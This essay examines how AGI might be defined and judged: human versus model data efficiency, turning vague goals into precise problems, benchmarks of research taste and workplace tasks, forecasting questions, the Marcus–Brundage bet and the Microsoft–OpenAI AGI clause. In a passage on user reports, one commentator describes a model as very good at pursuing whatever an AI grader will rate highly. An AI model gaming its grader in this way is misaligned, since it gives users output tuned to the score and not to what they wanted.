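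The gap between models and people is widest on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had only noticed that questions begin with a verb might move the first one and get "is the man who tall is happy?" Children hear few sentences that show which "is" to move, yet they learn the rule. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance on question formation, and that adding words within that range did not help. Other models, trained on transcripts of conversations with children, did not favor the rule that depends on sentence structure.

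A five-year-old who has heard 50 million words is thus ahead of models that have read twice as many. That refutes the claim that these models equal people from 50 million words on, at least in grammar. Models that read trillions of words handle such questions easily, so the result doesn't show that models stay behind as their data grows. The child also had eyes, hands and parents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning procedure as the cause.

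Bazin and colleagues have some evidence that the procedures differ. If models learned as children do, we would expect them to benefit from the kind of language that children hear. But GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from children's conversations or from Wikipedia, and the share of speech in the training data had no consistent effect across studies. These results could also mean that both kinds of text display ordinary grammar equally well, so I would not rely heavily on this evidence.

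Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the small models by showing them a few worked examples in the prompt, as people do with large models, but concluded that the ability to learn from such examples does not develop reliably on so little text. Earlier research had found that the mechanism behind this ability forms only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which is more than ten passes over 100 million words provide. Current models therefore acquire this skill from a great deal of data, and a child evidently doesn't need as much text to learn it.

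### Is poor data efficiency fundamental?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers who worry about the dangers of AGI, debated this in writing in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* They agreed that language models need much more data than people to learn the same thing, and that a person who knew everything a model knows could do far more with it, but they disagreed about the cause.

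Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind depends on a number of ideas about how to learn, and that AI researchers have few of them. Evolution found them because natural selection acts on whole lives, so a genetic change that makes someone think slightly better over 20 years has an advantage even if its effect is slow. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so he expects them to find the ideas that give quick results and miss the others. On this view, models use data inefficiently because they lack these ideas, and making them larger won't fix that.

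Demski had once held a similar view, that transformers could not represent human concepts and so had to memorize many cases where a person would use one general rule. He changed his mind when he read that BabyLM entrants had roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on human-scale data by adjusting the design and training on the same text repeatedly. His earlier view had implied that this was impossible. He added that larger models generally learn more from the same data, and compared current models to a parrot trained on the whole internet, whose limits might come from the size of its brain.

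Benson-Tilsen asked, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski replied that he would expect only GPT-2's level from such small budgets, and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level or higher on the same amount of data. He thought AI companies had not tried this because collecting more text had been the easier way to improve.

BabyLM supports Demski's narrower claim by showing that transformers can learn most ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. It gives little support to the extrapolation. Scores on BLiMP have not risen since 2024, though the rules have become stricter, and models at this scale don't develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is much of what separates GPT-4 from GPT-2. The argument from size is also weaker here because a larger model may memorize so few words, which is why teams in the challenge usually build small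 models. However, the entrants are mostly academic groups, and their results can't show what a company would achieve with a thousand times the budget.

Benson-Tilsen thought it unlikely that, within a few years, anyone would match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times less would have been closer to what he meant, which was ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would get two billion words, 700 times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on. This prediction is a much better test than equality in the limit because it specifies an amount of data and a level of performance, and a single successful training run would prove him wrong.

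### Whether automation requires efficient learning

If Benson-Tilsen is right and machines keep needing far more data than people, those machines might still be able to do most of the world's work. The criterion of equal data would then exclude systems that most people would want to know about.

The main argument that machines could make up for slow learning is that they can share what they learn. A person who learns to drive cannot transfer the skill to anyone else, so every driver has to start from scratch, whereas a skill learned by one machine can be copied to others. Suppose a person needs 50 hours of practice and a machine needs 2,500 times as many, or 125,000 hours. A million people learning to drive would spend 50 million hours, 400 times as many as the machine. In general, a machine with this handicap uses less experience overall whenever more than 2,500 people would otherwise have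 to learn the same skill. Machines are also fast and cheap enough to make up for slow learning by brute force. For example, a program can reread every published clinical trial to compare treatments, which no doctor has time to do. Machines also don't have to work the way people do to get the same results.

People who think efficient learning is necessary reply that work often involves things nobody has met before. Journalists and scientists have to understand new ideas from one or two examples, often before there is a body of data about them. Competitors also adapt to each other. Human players studied AlphaStar's play, found its weaknesses and began to beat it more often, and it could not change its play in response.

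Both sides cite driverless cars. Waymo's published crash figures compare well with those of human drivers, even though its systems learn far less efficiently than a teenager does. Skeptics replied in 2025 that the cars drove only in chosen areas and relied on remote staff for help, so driving, which most adults learn in a few weeks, had still not been automated in general.

Because many users can share what one system learns, each side seems to be right about a different kind of work. Learning 2,500 times more slowly hardly matters for translating, driving or preparing standard tax returns, which many people do in much the same way. It matters a great deal for the parts of a job that are specific to one firm, one patient or one month, where there may be only a handful of examples and nobody else who can use what the system learns. Whether "most work" can be automated without efficient learning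 therefore depends on how much of it is specific in this way, which is hard to judge from job titles.

A model that needs more data also needs more compute to process it, so someone who expects inefficient learners to automate most work within a few years has to assume that developers can afford the training runs and find the data. Some forecasters reply that known techniques could already make training far less wasteful.

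Much of this argument conflates how efficiently a system learns from scratch with how efficiently it learns something new after training, and the two have diverged since the argument began. A pretrained model has used thousands of times more words than a person by the time it is released, but it can then need very little data to learn something new, as GPT-6 Astra's best results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An employer who wants to know whether a system can handle next month's new procedure cares only about this later learning. The system fails the criterion of equal data from birth, but an employer has no particular reason to apply it.

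## Turning a vague goal into a precise problem

When an employer gives a system a new procedure to follow, someone has already decided what the procedure is for and written it down. Under the criterion of autonomous formalization, a general intelligence must do this itself and revise the result as it learns more.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, examined what separates a precise problem from a vague one. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions, and a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them:

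- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between in one framework, which Simon calls a problem space.
- The solver can also represent every move between states, including illegal moves that it might consider.
- Anything the solver learns about the problem fits into the same kind of framework.
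- If the problem involves the outside world, the framework predicts the effects of actions with complete accuracy.
- All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon then showed that even the standard examples are not fully well structured. A program can check a proof in formal logic, but a good prover may borrow an idea from outside the logic, such as an analogy with another proof, and nobody can list all such ideas in advance. Chess has a definite winner, but no program can calculate the best move, so programs pick the move they estimate is best. The opponent's replies then change the problem. Simon concluded that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that all problems are ill structured until somebody formalizes them for a solver.

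Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At first there is no test for a good design and no complete list of options. His list of possible materials includes camel's hides and ice. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget. As the architect works, each part of the house reminds them of further requirements. Thinking about the heating, for example, reminds them of the indoor temperature it must maintain and the coldest weather it must cope with. At any moment the architect is solving a small, well-structured problem, though the project as a whole remains ill structured.

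Simon thought a machine could work in the same way. One part would solve the current problem, and another would keep recognizing relevant facts in a large memory and changing the problem to take account of them. He saw no reason to think this required a new kind of technique, though he accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them.

### Making a clinic's waiting times fair

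Suppose the director of a clinic says, "Make our waiting times fair." The clinic takes 100 new patients a week. Twenty of them need an interpreter and wait 24 days for an appointment on average, while the other 80 wait 10 days. Whoever takes on the task has to decide what "fair" means here. It could mean that:

- everyone waits equally long
- the clinic sees people in the order in which they asked
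- the sickest people go first
- nobody waits longer for a reason unrelated to their health, such as language.

These meanings conflict, since putting the sickest first makes other people wait longer. If the director spoke up after complaints from patients who needed interpreters, the last meaning seems closest to what the director wanted. It suggests the measurable objective of reducing the 14-day gap between the two groups' average waits to zero without hiring more doctors.

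The table shows the current waits in days and three schedules a planner might propose. Half of the 80 patients who don't need an interpreter are urgent cases, compared with only four of the 20 who need one.

| Schedule | No interpreter: urgent | Routine | Average | Interpreter: urgent | Routine | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| A | 2 | 46 | 24 | 4 | 29 | 24 | 0 |
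| B | 2 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 11 | 2 | 20 | 16.4 | 5.4 |

Schedules A and B both achieve the objective perfectly. But A makes routine patients who don't need an interpreter wait 46 days instead of 18, which helps nobody. B makes urgent patients who need an interpreter wait eight days, four times as long as other urgent patients. C treats patients with equally urgent problems alike, and most people would probably call it the fairest, yet it has the worst score of the three. A gap remains under C only because a smaller share of the patients who need an interpreter are urgent.

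Nobody could tell from the score alone that the objective doesn't match what the director wanted. Somebody has to compare the schedules with the director's goal. A better objective would require equal waits for equally urgent patients, waits of at most two days for urgent patients, and no increase in the overall average, currently 12.8 days. C meets all three requirements, with an average of 12.1 days.

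The planner may then learn something that changes the problem again. Suppose the clinic's telephone menu is only in English, and a third of the callers who need an interpreter hang up before they book. The clinic's records start at the booking, so the averages leave these people out. If the wish was about people who need a doctor, waiting time should be measured from the first call, and a new telephone menu may do more good than any schedule.

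If the director gave a computer the improved objective, the computer would only have to arrange a timetable, which computers have done for decades. The criterion of autonomous formalization covers the earlier work of turning the director's vague goal into that objective.

### What people still do for the machine

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people still do nearly all of this earlier work for AI, a dependence he calls "anthropogenic debt". His list of what people contribute includes the training data, the network's design, the selection of problems, the measures of progress and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, adjusting the network's parameters.

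One of Roitblat's examples concerns Bongard problems, visual puzzles from a 1970 book. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. In 2018, a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well on them. He pretrained it on a million images made from 24 basic elements, then showed it five drawings from each group and asked which of two further drawings belonged with the left-hand group. Roitblat gives most of the credit to Kharagorgiev rather than the network, because the difficult part was turning an open question into a choice between two pictures.

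The human contribution is often hard to see. Roitblat describes a medical study that compared doctors with a language model working alone. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. He attributes the difference in results to the difference in prompts.

Roitblat also doubted that models could solve "insight problems", which become easy only once the solver finds the right way to describe them. Suppose you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard and have to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trying arrangements one by one would be slow, since even the full board has more than 12 million. It is quicker to notice that every domino covers one red and one black square. The missing corners have the same color, so 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other remain, and the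 task is impossible. Roitblat wrote that models could repeat insights that people had published but could not find new ones.

That claim is out of date. In December 2026, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so computers' skill at searching for counterexamples doesn't seem to explain the wave. Problems that experts have failed to solve for decades usually require a new way of looking at them, so AI systems evidently can restructure a problem.

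But all these problems had exact statements before any AI system began work, so nobody had to decide what would count as a solution. The results therefore refute Roitblat's claim about insight but not his main point, because finding a new way to reach a fixed goal is different from choosing the goal.

His list of human contributions also mixes design choices, such as the number of layers in a network, with the selection of problems and measures of progress. A system doesn't choose its own layers, but people don't choose the structure of their brains either, and we don't hold this against them. People do often choose their own problems and measures of progress at work, so only this part of the "debt" counts against a system under a criterion about formalizing goals.

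### Translating mathematics into a proof language

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a language such as Lean, is a narrow case of making something precise. A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so proofs meet Simon's condition that a solution can be tested mechanically. It is harder to check that the translation means the same as the original.

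To translate the sentence "If you subtract *b* from *a* and then add *b*, you get *a* back" into Lean, a translator has to choose what kind of numbers *a* and *b* are. If they are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 2. The translation is then false, although the original sentence is true. If *a* and *b* are integers, which can be negative, the translation is correct. Lean accepts both versions as meaningful statements.

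A translator can also make a statement too easy to prove. If it mistakenly adds the assumption that some number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. Lean would then accept a valid proof of an uninformative statement.

A tester can compare a translation with an expert's by having a program try to prove each from the other. But in ordinary logic any two theorems imply each other, even Pythagoras's theorem and "two plus two is four", because a theorem follows from any statement. The tester therefore has to restrict the program to short, simple steps, so that it accepts only statements that say nearly the same thing. This test will reject some good translations that express the idea differently, so a person has to read the rejected ones.

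In 1973 Simon wrote that theorem-proving programs usually failed on difficult theorems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, mentions a newly announced Lean proof that came via Anthropic's Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis says that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and Lean's main library had contained a short formal statement of it for years. With such a statement, people need to check only that it and the definitions behind it mean what mathematicians intend, and Lean can check the rest.

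Autoformalization is therefore only a mild test of making things precise, because the translator has to recover an exact meaning that the mathematician had in mind when writing the original sentence. The clinic's planner had to work out an exact meaning because the director had none in mind.

### Why the general case is hard to score

A tester scoring systems on the clinic task faces a dilemma. If the prompt asks for equal waits among equally urgent patients, the tester has already made the goal precise. If only the marking scheme requires this, a system that reasonably decides to see the sickest patients first loses marks for failing to guess the tester's preference. Most tests avoid the dilemma by stating the goal or setting it in advance. The projects in the Remote Labor Index come with a brief, and ARC-AGI-3 defines in advance what counts as winning each game.

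The tester could instead let the person with the wish judge the results. Other judges can be a poor substitute, as an experiment suggests. *TIGER* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas a particular researcher would prefer. For two human researchers, models trained on the researcher's own ratings were right 77% and 80% of the time, and models trained on the other's ratings were right 75% of the time for both. Models trained on ratings from Claude Haiku, an AI model, were right 54% and 46% of the time, which is about chance. Models trained on ratings from two other AI models were right between 53% and 67% of the time.

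In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) give a model a research goal and the results so far, and ask it to choose what to investigate next. They record whether its choice agrees with the directions the human authors proposed, consistently disagrees, or changes. The models often disagreed with the human authors, and different models tended to share some preferences. This method describes a model's taste without judging which answer is right, so it can't show whether a system meets any criterion.

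### Judging research ideas

Research is a good source of evidence about formalizing goals, because a researcher has to pick a question before anyone can test an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question might have motivated each one, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer the 45 questions the team kept. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and the test is to say which proposal in each pair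 the researcher preferred.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so Fable 5 barely beat guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

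The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the motivating question. Yet Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that fit with the question had driven the choice. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs, though there were only 18 of them. The models apparently took the question as given and graded the answers, when they should have judged whether the research was worth doing.

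The researchers also often disagreed about which proposal was better. Before any discussion or filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% figure comes from discarding most of the disagreement, so the test covers the easier cases, in which one proposal is clearly better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers' schedule supports this doubt, since they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions.

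*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests models on writing research proposals rather than judging them. Six language models received the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the experimenters compared with papers that appeared in 2026. The models often chose tasks and methods that researchers later used, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals below the human work, especially on likelihood of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

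Judging ideas by whether they match what people did next penalizes better ideas that nobody thought of, but the reviewers' ratings suggest that the unmatched ideas were mostly weak. The comparison still favors people, since failed human ideas rarely become papers. Even so, the result fits the clinic example, where saying that waiting times should be fairer is easier than finding an objective that works.

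### Work with incomplete instructions

Some testers now give models the kind of incomplete instructions that people get at work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files. The assignments include problems that the client did not know to mention. In one, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The rules let her exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if she lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates qualify but did not warn her that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027.

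Anna asked about two dates, but a good accountant would have seen that she wanted to avoid an unnecessary tax bill. The test can penalize an answer that misses this because tax law and professional standards determine what a client in her position needs to know. It therefore measures whether a system looks beyond the literal request, in a field where most people agree on what it should find. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more of both.

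*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test built from Epoch AI's regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather the context for itself, and graders apply the standards they expect of human colleagues. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own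 output to better human work.

A planner with these habits would have stopped at schedule A or B, which had perfect scores. The results come from a single organization whose staff graded the work against their own expectations, so part of the gap may reflect that organization's conventions. But a model that rates its own work above better work will have trouble with any task where it must detect that its objective is wrong.

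Users report similar problems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgment, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

Other models do better with loose requests. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how he told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects cities are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and wrote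 a marketing plan with prices. Mollick's request was more precise than the clinic director's because it included a target and a time limit, but the system still had to decide what kind of business to start. Whether the business earns $20,000 will be a much better test than how impressive the plan looks.

An Anthropic engineer gave the same model a shorter request, to design a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, and produced a system that boots on a laptop. That much unaided planning is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's view that people leave only simple computations to the machine. But people already know roughly what an operating system does, so the model could take its requirements from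 thousands of existing examples.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks hide how much vagueness matters, because testers choose tasks they can score mechanically, which favors clearly defined problems over messy ones. He points to figures from inside AI companies that are lower than benchmark trends would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

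Vague goals can't be the whole explanation, however. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Such code is comparatively easy to test for speed and correctness, so one would expect agents to do better at it if unclear goals were the main obstacle.

### Figuring things out, and getting help

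Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks of AGI as a system that can figure out how to do things it does not already know how to do. His example of something AI could not yet do is founding a company and growing it, over several years and without help, to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He chose such an extreme example because some people can't imagine what would be left for a model to achieve once it had passed an exam full of PhD-level questions.

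One objection is that almost no human could do this either, so the example sets the bar at the top of the human range. Byrnes says the company was an illustration, not part of his definition. That is a fair answer, but his definition must still specify a level of ability, just as a definition based on cross-domain parity must specify which human to compare against.

A more serious objection is that people also get much of their framing from others. Simon's architect talks to the client, uses handbooks and calls in specialists. Simon also quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which no one person turned the general wish into a precise problem. The First Sea Lord and his staff stated in general terms the speed, range, guns and armor they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction turned these into several rough schemes with sizes and costs, and the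 Sea Lords chose among them. Engineers, gunnery officers and electricians then added their own requirements. When these clashed, the departments met to agree on compromises. About fourteen departments had a say in the final details.

A criterion that requires one system to formalize a goal alone would therefore be stricter than anything the navy required of an officer. It seems fairer to let the system ask questions, look up precedents and consult experts, as a person in the same job would. Developers already encourage some of this. In advice that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic told users of Claude Fable 5 to let the model interview them about what to build. It also told them to give the model success criteria for checking its results, so they still had to know what success would look like.

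If the system may ask questions, it should be judged by how much it leaves the other person to decide. A good consultant might ask the clinic's director whether urgent patients should go first, so a system can reasonably ask that too. But if it asks her to define fairness, choose the measure and approve each change, it has left most of the problem to her.

A tester could make this comparison directly. The clinic's director would give the same sentence to a human consultant and an AI system, answer questions from both, and choose between the finished plans without knowing which was which. The tester would also count the decisions that each had left to the director. This test wouldn't need a single correct formalization, because the director would be the judge. But it would be slow and expensive, and each director would supply only one data point. She might also change her mind about what she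 wanted after seeing the plans, and the tester would then have to decide which opinion to count.

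## Deciding whether a criterion has been met

The clinic's director can decide whether a plan grants her wish because the wish was hers. Nobody has the same authority to decide whether AGI has been achieved, so people who forecast it, bet on it or write it into a contract have to agree beforehand on who will judge and on what evidence.

Suppose two lawyers bet on whether an AI system can write a good legal brief. They have to specify the task, since a brief about a parking fine is much easier than one for a constitutional court. They need a named judge, and a deadline so that the lawyer who backs the system can't put off conceding indefinitely. They also need rules on tools and attempts. A system that can search a case database will invent fewer cases, and a system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. They should agree in advance how to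 count borderline results, such as a brief that cites only real cases but misstates what one of them decided.

A benchmark supplies fixed tasks and usually automatic marking, but seldom the other terms needed to decide whether a criterion has been met, such as which harness a model may use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, so a bet on whether any model would reach 90% in 2026 would have ended in a dispute if it had not specified the harness.

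### The Metaculus questions

On the website Metaculus, people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, so every question needs a rule for how it resolves. The older of its two best-known questions on AGI opened in January 2020. Its early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined AGI as "a single unified software system" that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person. The title now refers to "weakly general AI", but the four requirements are much the same.

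One clause uses Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must refer to the trophy. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick counted three of the four clauses as met in February 2026.

| What the system must do | First success, by Mollick's count |
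|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | None |

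Each of the three successes is open to dispute. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, has lapsed, so nobody can win its silver medal. Metaculus resolved its separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from an experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* People chatted for five minutes with both a person and the model, then guessed which was human, and they picked the model 73% of the time. Somebody still has to decide whether five minutes is long enough to meet the criterion.

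The Winograd clause calls for a robust version of the test, such as the larger Winogrande set, so a good score on the original schemas may not satisfy it. The SAT clause originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders can rarely check this limit for a model trained on much of the internet, though it was a sensible precaution when developers chose their training sets by hand.

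Mollick's three successes also come from three different models, while the question requires a single system. Metaculus says a "unified" system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays the Atari game. A single current model could probably meet those three clauses, but someone has to run the Atari test as well, and developers gain little from a good score on a game from the 1980s. Whether a model meets the remaining clause may therefore depend on whether anyone makes the effort to test it.

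The rules for deciding whether a system qualifies are fairly loose. The early wording accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that the system can do all four things. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Metaculus' other question has stricter criteria. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, whereas the four tasks in the weak question had to be easy for a typical graduate. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview. It must also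 control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions.

OpenAI's o1 passed the 90% average on the exam questions in 2024. The minimum for each subject is harder to interpret, because a system that answers correctly could still fail a subject whose answer key contains many errors. Assembling the model car is the requirement that better chatbots alone cannot meet. Anyone who agrees with Morris and colleagues that AGI concerns only non-physical tasks will think this requirement does not belong in the question.

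The forecasts differ by years. An early median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), from 1,663 forecasters, was 2 May 2027. For the general question, Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 on 15 March 2026, from about 1,800 forecasters. The copy on the other site has the same criteria but gave an expected date of 2036. Part of that difference may be because an expected date is an average, which a few very late forecasts can move by years. The September 2032 median predates the release of Astra, the model that started the latest argument.

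### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Forecasts of when machines will pass a test depend on the test's difficulty, but they also change with wording, even between two questions that mean almost the same thing. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the corresponding year was 2116.

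An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to take over every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, let alone 69 years later. Perhaps "task" makes people think of short, self-contained work such as translating a page, while "all occupations" makes them think of surgeons and priests. In the 2022 survey the two dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so a year of progress moved the first forecast 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Both 2023 dates are now obsolete, but the gap between them is still a good reason to distrust any date for AGI given without the exact question.

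### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet with more careful rules. Marcus is a well-known skeptic of generative AI, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that a panel will decide whether AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both accept that eight would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

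Four of the tasks are ones that they would expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*, without inventing facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

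Two require expert ability:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.

The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do:

- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

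A system that does all six of the easier tasks still needs two of the last four, so almost every human would lose this bet. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way to make concrete the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, and counts writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay among the things such an adult can do. This misreads the list, because Marcus and Brundage put screenplays in the hardest group and their list is ten months older than that definition.

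The bet's terms work well for tests that nobody has run. A task counts if it was technically feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but a set of ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The two bettors will choose the judges together, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. After criticism of the mathematics task, the bettors specified 20 papers from different fields, all of which the AI must translate correctly. They set no such rule for "Pulitzer-caliber", which depends on the judges' taste.

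Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needed to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect a gain. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the winner only chooses which charities receive the money. The stakes are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than the odds suggest.

On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later he put Astra's total at one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus wrote the tasks, and even he gave different totals within a week, but only the panel's count will matter.

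AI has since come closer to completing some of the hardest tasks. Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and notes that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematics counts as science, few discoveries have a better claim to be Nobel-caliber. The judges would still have to decide whether Alpöge's part is compatible with the bet's requirement of "little or no human involvement". Zvi also writes that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing. If they fail at both books and screenplays, they have to succeed at all eight other tasks.

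### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A vague criterion is more dangerous in a contract than in a bet, because one party can gain billions of dollars by interpreting it differently. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' statements until it ended.

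OpenAI's public definition of AGI, in its charter, leaves open how to count "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a different definition, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

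The profit criterion concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which is harder to check than profits already earned. If OpenAI had earned $10 billion and forecast another $90 billion from the same model, Microsoft could have disputed the forecast, and the accounts could not have settled the dispute. Profit is also a poor sign of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from one very popular narrow product, while a system as capable as any human might earn nothing if competitors gave similar systems away.

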